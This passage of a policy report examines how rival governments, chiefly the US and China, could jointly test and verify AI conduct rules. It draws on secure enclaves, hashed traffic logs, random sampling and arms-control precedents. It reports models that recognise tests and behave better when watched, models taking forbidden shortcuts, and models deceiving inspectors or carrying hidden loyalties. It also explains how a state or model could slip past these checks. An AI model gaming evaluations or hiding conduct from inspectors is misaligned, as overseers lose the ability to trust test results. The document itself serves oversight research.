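The studies of political refusals found that a model can behave differently in English and Chinese, so a combined score could hide a failure in one language. Splitting 3,000 tests without a failure evenly gives 1,500 per language, and the failure rate in each could then be as high as 0.2%.

Translation can change a question's meaning. The Chinese word *zhiling* can mean a command or an instruction, while *tishi* is the usual term for a prompt. A system might deny having received any *zhiling* even though its system prompt contained pages of guidance, and graders could disagree about whether the answer was false. People from both countries should work together to write the questions in both languages and try them on ordinary models before any inspection.

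RealityTest, which the UK's AISI released in June 2026, offers a starting point. It tests a related behavior, whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It covers five languages, in text and speech, and draws on the ways real users ask the question.

### When the model suspects a test

The institute has also documented a more serious problem. A model that recognizes a test may behave well during it and differently in use, so its score measures only how it behaves when observed. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

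That could weaken a promise based on tests. If the model voiced suspicion in the same share of 3,000 clean tests, it voiced none in only 120. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, only those 120 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't, and the possible failure rate rises from roughly 0.1% to 2.5%. At 10 million tasks a day, that means up to 250,000 failures a day instead of 10,000. These figures may understate the problem, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

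Models can consider the possibility without acting on it, however, and the evidence about their behavior is mixed. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

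By contrast, all six models that Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looked at how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the results in opposite directions.

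Test awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Developers have not yet measured the effect well. In audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, the model's behavior had changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

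Both countries have the problem. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near the American level within a few months. Constantin (2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. So neither government can assume that its own tests are sound while doubting the other's.

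One way drafters can reduce the damage is to make consistency a rule of its own. Anthropic's constitution already encourages Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Testers could run the same cases with and without signs of a test, and with different stated purposes, and the rule could limit how much the results differ. If the limit were five percentage points, Fable 5.2 would fail and Fable 5.1 would pass, based on peralice's figures. But Fable 5.1 cheated more than half the time either way, so the rule would be useful only alongside a limit on failures.

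The clause should also say that believing it was in a simulation does not excuse a model's false answer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failure then counts fully, but a clean result counts for less if the model suspected it was in a simulation.

Testers can also study how AI models behave in ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and use, and simulating deployment, in addition to running fixed tests. A rival government would rarely let foreigners read its AI agents' daily records, so this method is mainly for domestic overseers.

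The inspector clause is less exposed to this problem than most clauses because it governs conduct during inspections. A model that tells the truth whenever it sees an inspector's credentials is following the rule. The model might still distinguish a staged inspection from a real one and lie only when the secret is real. Inspectors could check for this by asking, during a real inspection, some questions whose answers they already know from another source.

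### Writing tests together

Rivals can write a test together without showing each other their best models. They could agree openly on the categories of question and the grading rules, then each write half of the cases in secret. Neither could train its model on the other's half in advance, and each could ask about what it most feared. Both could then try the whole test on an open-weight model that neither considers sensitive, and on a copy trained to lie at a known rate. If the test failed to detect the lying copy, they would know to improve the test before using it on anything important.

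The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has done some of this among friendly governments. In its first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. The test covered academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Bucknall and colleagues note that the pilot used software two members had already built, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

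Singapore led a second exercise in 2025, in which the institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and AI and human graders differed in how reliably they judged the answers. The institutes concluded that translations needed to fit the local culture and that human graders needed clearer guidelines.

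A third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Methods for testing agents were still immature, so the institutes focused on how to run such tests, using tasks from public benchmarks. The exercise is therefore poor evidence of how safe any model was.

Rivals could reuse most of these methods, but the exercises provide little evidence about whether rivals could work together. The network started without China, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call unfortunate in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, and no Chinese institute joined any of the three exercises. The United States is not among the participants named for the second and third exercises either. The participants had little reason to suspect one another of designing tests to embarrass them or extract their secrets.

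### The risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues examined what could go wrong if rivals cooperated on technical AI safety. They identify four risks:

- The work may advance AI capabilities worldwide, including harmful ones.
- It may help one rival more than the other.
- It may expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a country's power grid.
- It may give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a back door in shared software.

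They then compared work on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and judged the first two less difficult for rivals. They did not conclude that governments should avoid the other two.

Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it checks a claim that one side has already made, whereas an evaluation tries to discover something new. In the inspector example, an evaluation measures how often the model answers falsely, and verification checks whether the reported count is accurate. The parties can restrict verification to facts they have agreed to share. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Their main worry is that a partner could hide a flaw in the checking tool and use it to fake compliance.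 Developing the tool in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder.

Shared protocols put existing knowledge into common terms, so neither side has to reveal much. A common definition of an AI incident, for instance, would let both governments count failures the same way without exchanging software. The political danger is that states and companies often use standards to favor their own industries.

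Infrastructure is riskier because it serves many purposes. A shared computing cluster could train a dangerous model as well as test a safe one. Evaluations can reveal the techniques that bring out a model's best performance, and those techniques may also improve the model. For example, asking models to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers later built it into some products. Someone trying to create a dangerous ability could also use a precise test for it to measure how close they were.

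But the risk varies widely between evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing cyberattack skills may require secret information, while testing a model's tendency to produce false content need not. A joint honesty test therefore falls at the safer end of the riskier category. A joint test of whether models help with weapons would be riskier, so rivals might do better to agree on a reporting format and keep their test questions secret.

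MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese experts to exchange testing protocols and safety techniques in parallel, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. They advise against aiming for a binding treaty or even shared norms. They think the talks might eventually turn to red lines and limits on releasing models, but only after some trust has returned. They also point to a mismatch at the two countries' 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

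Their approach suits the early work on question formats, grading and trials on public models, which requires no promises. But an exchange of methods leaves each government free to choose its own failure limit, ignore a bad result or skip the retest after an update. Governments need to negotiate a text that sets those terms, and technical experts should help write it, since a diplomat might accept "no failures in 3,000 tests" without knowing that it permits a failure rate of 0.1%.

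## Verifying the rule without exposing the model

Governments can count each other's data centers, but they can't see how the AI inside them behaves. Across the 500 machines covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and needed as much power as 250,000 households, which would make it hard to hide from a rival. But a rival couldn't tell from its power use whether its models deceived inspectors, because it would use about the same amount either way.

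Country B could question country A's public chatbots, as any customer can. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three limits of this approach. Country A may have models that it doesn't offer to the public. A dishonest operator might recognize the testers by their questions or internet addresses. And even if the answers were good, country B would learn little about how country A had trained the model.

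A more promising approach is to test a model's conduct under agreed conditions and then prove that the tested model is the one in use. After the test, B has to check facts about files and machines, which is easier than watching conduct. A has to prove four claims:

1. This model passed the agreed tests.
2. This same model is what A's computers run.
3. Nobody has altered it since the tests.
4. No other powerful model runs elsewhere.

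"Model" again means the whole system, not only the weights. Baker and colleagues divide the task slightly differently, but their point that a cheat will target the weakest check applies to any such list. If B would catch an altered model 95% of the time but a hidden data center only 20% of the time, A would build the hidden data center, and B's real chance of catching A would be 20%.

A also fears that B will steal its model weights, and B wants to keep its test questions secret from A. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that confidential ways of checking claims about advanced AI could help limit escalation between states.

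### Testing a model in secret

A starts with a cryptographic commitment to one model. It puts the model's files through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and gives B the string. The same files always produce the same string, while changing one letter of the system prompt produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the files or construct other files that match it. (B might guess a short text such as a system prompt and hash its guesses until one matched, so A adds a random number first.)

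The test can then take place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code and hides its data even from the computer's owner. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. It worked as follows:

1. Anthropic and AISI each put their material on their own server, along with a fake version in the same format.
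2. A researcher wrote the test using the fakes.
3. Both organizations read and approved the code, and agreed who would receive the results.
4. The enclave's hardware signed a statement of what software it was running, so that both could confirm it was the approved software.
5. The actual material entered the enclave in encrypted form, the test ran, and the enclave sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

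The trial protected no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. The researcher could see the model's architecture. The process took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds to move the files and run the test. People spent most of the time agreeing on what to run, and two hostile governments would need much longer.

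A later trial did use real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation organization AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. The enclaves were in Google's cloud, so the testers relied on the hardware to keep Google from seeing inside them. In the United States, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' data.

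Rivals would try much harder than these partners to break the protection. Baker and colleagues note that researchers with small budgets have defeated the hardware security of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to accept a signature from the other country's chip as proof about that country's model.

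But a test needs only a few machines, so the two governments could guard them physically. In one arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, B supplies and operates a small cluster of computers, while A monitors everything that leaves the room. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center that the parties build and secure together. Either arrangement would let A confirm that B received only the agreed result.

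That result can be very small. A pass or fail is one bit, and a count of failures between 0 and 10,000 needs 14 bits. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits. B would learn far more if its human graders had to read the model's answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do such work, because the parties could wipe the auditors' memory afterward, but both governments would then have to trust the auditors.

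### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A could commit to a well-behaved model, let B test it and then run a different one. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a way to detect this without any digital chip that both sides trust:

1. An optical splitter copies everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers, which might contain a few hundred chips.
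2. A simple device called a network tap hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes to B. A checks these against its own copy and retransmits the signal, so that its timing can't carry a hidden message.
3. A stores the original traffic and keeps a list of what each piece was, such as an answer from a particular model.
4. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random, and A has to deliver the matching traffic to sealed computers inside the same data center.
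5. At least three sets of computers examine it: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, reruns the declared model on the same input and compares the outputs.
6. The verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree.

If A can't produce the traffic, it fails the check. If the recomputed output differs from what A claimed, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. The fast chips that rerun the model never receive A's claimed output, so a corrupted chip can't repeat it without doing the calculation.

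Exact recomputation is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it started from the left, but as 101 if it added the two small numbers first. AI chips may change the order depending on how many requests they process together. Cankaya argues that the sealed computers can reproduce an output exactly if A records the number of requests, the type of chip, the software and a few other details. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, but has not optimized the method for speed.

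These checks can also show that nobody has altered the model, as long as they continue. If inspectors verified the model only in January, A could retrain it in February. A subtle change might leave most answers the same but would alter the model's internal signals, so Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of those signals. For a legitimate update, A would register a new hash and repeat the agreed tests.

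B could also check what is in a server's memory by having a device request a random piece of the data A says is there and time the reply. Reading it from the server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. To show that no secret model remained, A could fill the memory with random data and let B check samples of it. Filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing device on a network can tell one server's memory from another's.

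### What 300 random checks prove

B can't rerun everything A's computers do, but it can check a random sample. Suppose 1% of A's records are false, perhaps because an untested model produced the outputs. As with tests of conduct, 300 random checks would find at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, well above the 67% needed between impatient governments in the earlier model of cheating.

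| Random checks | Chance of finding a false record if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, not on the size of the data center, so auditing even a very large one is practical. But in Cankaya's example of 200,000 chips handling about 17 billion requests a day, if 1% of the records were false, that would be 170 million a day.

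Sampling is therefore good at catching large-scale breaches, such as serving an untested model to the public, but not rare ones. If A used a forbidden model for only 1,000 of those 17 billion requests, B would need about 51 million checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. A general who planned a coup in a single long conversation would almost certainly escape detection.

The 95% figure also assumes that B picks the records after A has committed to them, and that every check of a false record detects it. If checks missed half of the false records, the figure would fall to 78%. Technical faults can also cause false alarms. If 0.1% of genuine records failed to reproduce, an innocent A would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks, so the governments would have to allow for a normal rate of faults.

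These checks cover only the machines in the log. Suppose A logs the work of 100,000 chips and runs a secret model on another 10,000. B picks its samples from the log, so no check can reach the secret machines. A could pass any number of checks, because every record in the log would be true.

### Looking for other models

A could run an undeclared model inside a known data center or in one that B hasn't found. In a known data center, sensors could measure the chips' power use and compare it with what the declared work should need. These estimates would have a margin of error, and at a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% margin could hide 5,000 chips running all the time. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as using thousands of chips for several months, so the margin alone could hide a large-scale project.

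To find hidden data centers, inspectors would mostly track chips. They could register each chip at the factory under an identifier that is hard to fake, then inspect random samples of the chips not yet destroyed. Tracking chips is more reliable than searching for buildings, because a government can put a data center underground and developers can increasingly spread training over many small sites. Satellite images, financial records and suppliers of specialized equipment could still point inspectors to suspicious sites. The main gap is the many chips that companies have already sold without such records.

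People disagree about how much a government could hide. In a podcast summary of the plan behind the *AI 2040* scenario, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But in *Additional research for Plan A*, the team that wrote the scenario reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

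For a rule about conduct, even 1% could be too much. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running a finished one for a few users takes far fewer. An intelligence agency could keep a copy without its safeguards on a few racks of servers, and counting chips would probably never reveal it. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale work and acknowledge that dangerous uses may not require it. A can therefore hope to prove only that it isn't training another powerful model or running one widely.

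### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six largely independent approaches. They recommend using several together, so that a government would have to evade all of them.

| Approach | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of which model produced which output | Basic versions exist, but secure ones need years of work | The inspected country controls the chips and can attack them |
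| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between chips | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment | Nobody has fully worked out how to analyze the data |
| Physical sensors | Power use shows how much the chips did, and trusted computers rerun samples | Needs research, but could work with existing chips | A wide margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report breaches to inspectors in confidence | Nearly ready | Depends on who knows and how loyal they are |
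| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Nearly ready | People can agree to lie |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal breaches | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Approaches that rely on people are the quickest to set up. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a project on that scale would be hard to keep secret. But a government could pick a small group of loyal engineers, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the work. An employee who told foreign inspectors about a secret military model would also risk prosecution unless the agreement protected such reports, and the employee would have to trust that protection.

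Costs depend mostly on whether governments have to replace chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding devices to existing chips should be much cheaper. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For Colossus, which had $7 billion of hardware, that would be under $700 million, and ideally under $70 million. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that the *AI 2040* plan would cost a few billion dollars for the first equipment, then perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center.

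Estimates of the time needed vary more. Cankaya aims to install the system within weeks or months, but nobody has built it yet. Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, while new security features in chips would take several years. They judged that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centers, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date and expect the technical approaches to remain evadable until research makes substantial progress.

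The longer estimates are more convincing for an agreement between rivals, because after a device is built, intelligence agencies would have to try to break it before either government relied on it. If B is worried about a six-month lead, it may have little more to rely on in time than interviews, whistleblowers, its own spies and a few secure tests.

Interest in verification technology is growing. Amodo, which develops verification equipment, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that in July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

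A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof might eventually replace the sealed computers. It would let A show that a particular model had produced an output without revealing the model's weights or the conversation. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips, or 0.05% of a 200,000-chip data center, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, B could rule out a false share above 0.028% with 95% confidence. A model 100 times larger would require about ten times as much computation to produce each proof. But most such proof systems still require A to publish the model's architecture, and they don't yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

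### How much each side must reveal

*AI 2040* compares four levels of transparency for a deal that would also control AI research, and estimates how much of each country's progress in algorithms would leak.

| Option | What outsiders could learn | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, code and experiments, but not the weights or much of the training data | 67% |
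| Filtered transparency | Reports that both sides approve, plus whatever researchers remember when they leave | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on site without outside contact | 14% |
| Shutdown | That no large-scale AI research is taking place | No new algorithms to leak |

The team calls these figures very rough and says its members are not security experts. The figures are most useful for showing why secrecy is difficult. Even with filtered reports, nearly half of the progress leaks, mainly because researchers can memorize an idea and take it home. To stop that, governments would have to keep researchers on site, which few would accept for long.

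The team prefers total transparency because it considers badly designed regulation a bigger danger than secret projects, and outside experts can correct mistakes only if they see the evidence. But this option would give the United States' rival about two-thirds of its advances, and Friedman considers access to algorithms one of the concessions Washington is least likely to make. The plan would make the weights safer by limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, but someone who managed to use the whole connection could still steal a one-terabyte model in 12 days. Everything sent out would also go into a public database, which would make such a theft harder to hide.

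A rule about conduct can require much less disclosure. Under Cankaya's design, B would receive hashes, test results and the number of chips, none of which contains an algorithm. The greatest risk is in the sealed room, where B's computers process A's secrets. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room may need only about three racks of equipment, so A could guard it far more strictly than a whole data center.

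Hidden loyalties are the main exception, because B would want to see how A had trained the model. *AI 2040* argues that total research transparency would almost eliminate them, since anyone could follow the record of how a model got its goals. That seems too optimistic, because the plan would keep much of the training data secret, and somebody could plant a loyalty there.

### Which behaviors B could verify

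B could soonest verify behaviors that tests can measure in a commercial system running in a declared data center.

| Candidate | What B could verify | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty to overseers | Soon: truthful answers to inspectors in secure tests | Lies to A's own officials |
| Refusal of weapons help | Soon: refusals by models that companies run themselves | Altered copies of open-weight models |
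| Openness to inspection | Soon: whether A admits inspectors and answers their checks | Different conduct when the model recognizes a test |
| Staying within limits | In part: test results, and the record after an incident | Agents on unlogged machines |
| No hidden loyalties | In part: that the model is the tested one, and some of its training | A loyalty that the tests and searches missed |
| Refusal of help against governments | In part: refusals by public services | Secret use by the state |
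| Human decision over force | Almost nothing at present | Weapons that carry their own AI |

Committed logs would be particularly useful after an incident. If one of A's agents attacked a hospital in B, A might call it a malfunction. But B would already have hashes of the agent's traffic, so A could not rewrite the record. The sealed computers could then check whether anyone had ordered the attack, as long as the agent had run on logged machines.

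A model with a hidden loyalty could pass every technical check. Its hash would match, its outputs would reproduce exactly, and nobody would have altered it since the tests. B would have to check its training to learn more. A could commit to its training data and to saved versions of the model, and the sealed computers could rerun random stretches of the training to confirm that the data had produced the model. They could then search the data for signs of a planted loyalty. But a developer might fake parts of the training record, and Cankaya lists detecting back doors among the unsolved problems.

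State use is hard to verify because A could secretly use an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya considers this the hardest breach to detect, since only the purpose is wrong. Software in the sealed room could read sampled conversations and report the suspicious ones. For a public chatbot, that could expose a large propaganda campaign. But A's army would be very reluctant to put its war plans in a room with B's computers, and sampling would probably miss a single plot against B's leaders.

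Human control of weapons is the furthest from being verifiable. Harack and colleagues judge that governments can verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited degree today, and would still face serious limits after five years of work. A drone can carry its own chip far from any network tap, and an inspector who examined the drone closely might learn how to defeat it. A signed record of each approval would show that somebody had approved the strike, but not that they had time to consider it. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and fit with monitors before an army moved them to a secret location. That might help verify systems that plan attacks, but it would not help with drones that carry their own chips.

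## Lessons from arms control and from neutral technologies

In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships should behave around each other. Neither government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site until 1988. Rivals have made many agreements without much trust, and most are old enough to judge by their results. AI differs from ships, warheads and chemicals in ways that weaken some of the lessons from these agreements.

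### Safer encounters and safer warheads

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly risked collision to make each other give way. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes deliberate bumping, mock attacks and a Soviet bomber that crashed into the Norwegian Sea in 1968, killing its crew, after flying close to an American aircraft carrier several times. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 banned much of this, and neither navy had to give up any ships or weapons. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required ships to stay out of each other's formations and spy ships to keep a safe distance from whatever they were watching. It also banned simulating attacks, shining lights at the other side's bridge and performing aerobatics over its ships.

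The two sides had partly different reasons for the agreement. According to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, by the historian David Winkler, the Soviets apparently feared that one of their young, inexperienced officers might start a superpower confrontation. The Soviet Navy also gained status. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes an American delegate who thought the agreement set the Soviet Navy apart from the other Soviet services because it let that navy deal directly with the US Navy. The Americans saw the agreement as a technical arrangement that kept their crews safer.

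A breach was easy to notice because the crew it endangered saw it happen. A captain whose ship had nearly been rammed reported it, and the complaint went through the naval attaché in the other capital instead of the foreign ministry. Officers from both navies met once a year to review the cases.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations were improving anyway, which may explain part of the fall, but the agreement also worked when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of six breaches in eight days around one of its ships in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the navy could seek redress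 at the review, and that a delay might let Moscow claim the Americans had broken the accord. The delegation went to Moscow but turned down the lavish excursions.

In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, its navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for wreckage. The United States protested through the agreed channel, and the harassment stopped. Navy Secretary John Lehman said that year that the Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers, after Soviet complaints.

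The agreement covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had sailed close to Crimea to assert a right of passage. McKinney adds that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so it is unclear whether Soviet officers also thought the other side was usually at fault. The rules did not end the rivalry either. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts about 2,900 incidents between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020, around 85% of them interceptions in the air. Many of those may have been safe, so the figure is not a count of breaches. The two navies were still holding their annual review in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement*.

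Pedrozo argued against a similar agreement with China, for reasons that also matter for AI. The Soviet Union and the United States both wanted free access to the oceans, whereas China objected to American military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Most of the harassment came from Chinese civilian agencies, cargo ships and fishing boats, which an agreement between navies would not have bound. In 2009, for example, two cargo ships tried to snag a cable that an American surveillance ship was towing, then stopped in front of the ship. Pedrozo also thought an agreement would give China's navy undeserved prestige, but the two governments adopted non-binding rules for military encounters in 2014. An AI agreement that covered only government agencies would similarly fail to bind private actors.

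The United States asked for even less when it shared the idea of permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. There was no treaty or inspection, and the United States could not have seen whether the Soviet Union ignored the idea. That hardly mattered, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop a rogue officer from launching, and the Soviet Union developed its own locks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could similarly share a technique that reliably stops an AI from replicating without approval, provided the technique reveals nothing sensitive. That state would still not know whether the recipient used it.

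### Measuring a bomb

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon and Brezhnev wanted a success to announce at their summit, and they gave up little by agreeing to the limit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that both countries were free to test larger warheads until 1976. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, under a provision known as the "whoops" clause. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were observing it in the meantime.

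A breach would show up in the explosion's seismic waves, but the two test sites stood on different rock. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves, so a Soviet test of the same size looked bigger. When American scientists applied their Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they got an estimate of 300 kilotons. In 1977 an American review panel accepted that Soviet readings needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. Legal Soviet tests near the limit therefore appeared to exceed it, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

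Officials also misused the margin of error. They described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not count on an error in its favor.

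In 1988 the two governments arranged the Joint Verification Experiment, in which teams from both countries made on-site measurements of one explosion in Nevada and another at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans favored a method that used a cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the explosion's power. At the Nevada test, this method measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismic instruments, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140. The State Department declared that the test had complied.

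The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the project with making ratification possible. Two leading Soviet participants valued the personal contact with American scientists more than the measurements. Earlier unofficial contacts had also helped bring the project about. In 1985, Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, was advocating a joint seismic project when a Soviet scientist revealed that Moscow would let foreigners install instruments around its main test site.

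Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used doubts about verification as a pretext for avoiding a complete test ban. They were hardly neutral, since Paine worked for the same council, which supported a ban, and van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some in government saw time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques as a way to stave off a ban. Demands for better verification of AI could also be a pretext for avoiding an agreement, so critics of an agreement should have to say what evidence would satisfy them.

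The episode also supports trying AI tests on a known case first and allowing for small, accidental failures. Combining methods also reduces uncertainty. If two methods each have an uncertainty factor of two and their errors are independent, the combined factor is 2 to the power 1/√2, or about 1.6. With three such methods it is about 1.5, which narrows the range for a 150-kiloton test from 75–300 kilotons with one method to roughly 100–225. Combining AI tests would help less if a model recognized all of them as tests, because their errors would not be independent.

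### Looking without taking

Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and Moscow rejected it as spying. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 revived the idea for NATO and the former Warsaw Pact. It gave countries without good satellites their own pictures, and it gave Russia flights over NATO in return. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) sets out rules that limited what the visitor could take and what the host could hide:

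- The visitor gave at least 72 hours' notice before arriving and submitted a flight plan at least 24 hours before takeoff.
- The host could ask for changes only for safety or logistics, and could not close any part of its territory.
- The host received a copy of everything the aircraft recorded.
- No country could fly more missions than it had to accept. The United States had a quota of 42 a year, and so did Russia and Belarus together.

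Under the Open Skies Treaty, a refused or shortened flight was an obvious breach. Members flew more than 1,500 missions between 2002 and 2019, but the treaty still lost the two countries that mattered most, even though the cameras worked throughout. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) records that the United States left in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on access. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes how Russia then feared that America's allies would pass their pictures to the United States, and demanded a legally binding promise that they would not. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum, and Russia left in December 2021. An AI agreement that included allies would need to settle early who may see inspection results, and what happens to that right when a member leaves.

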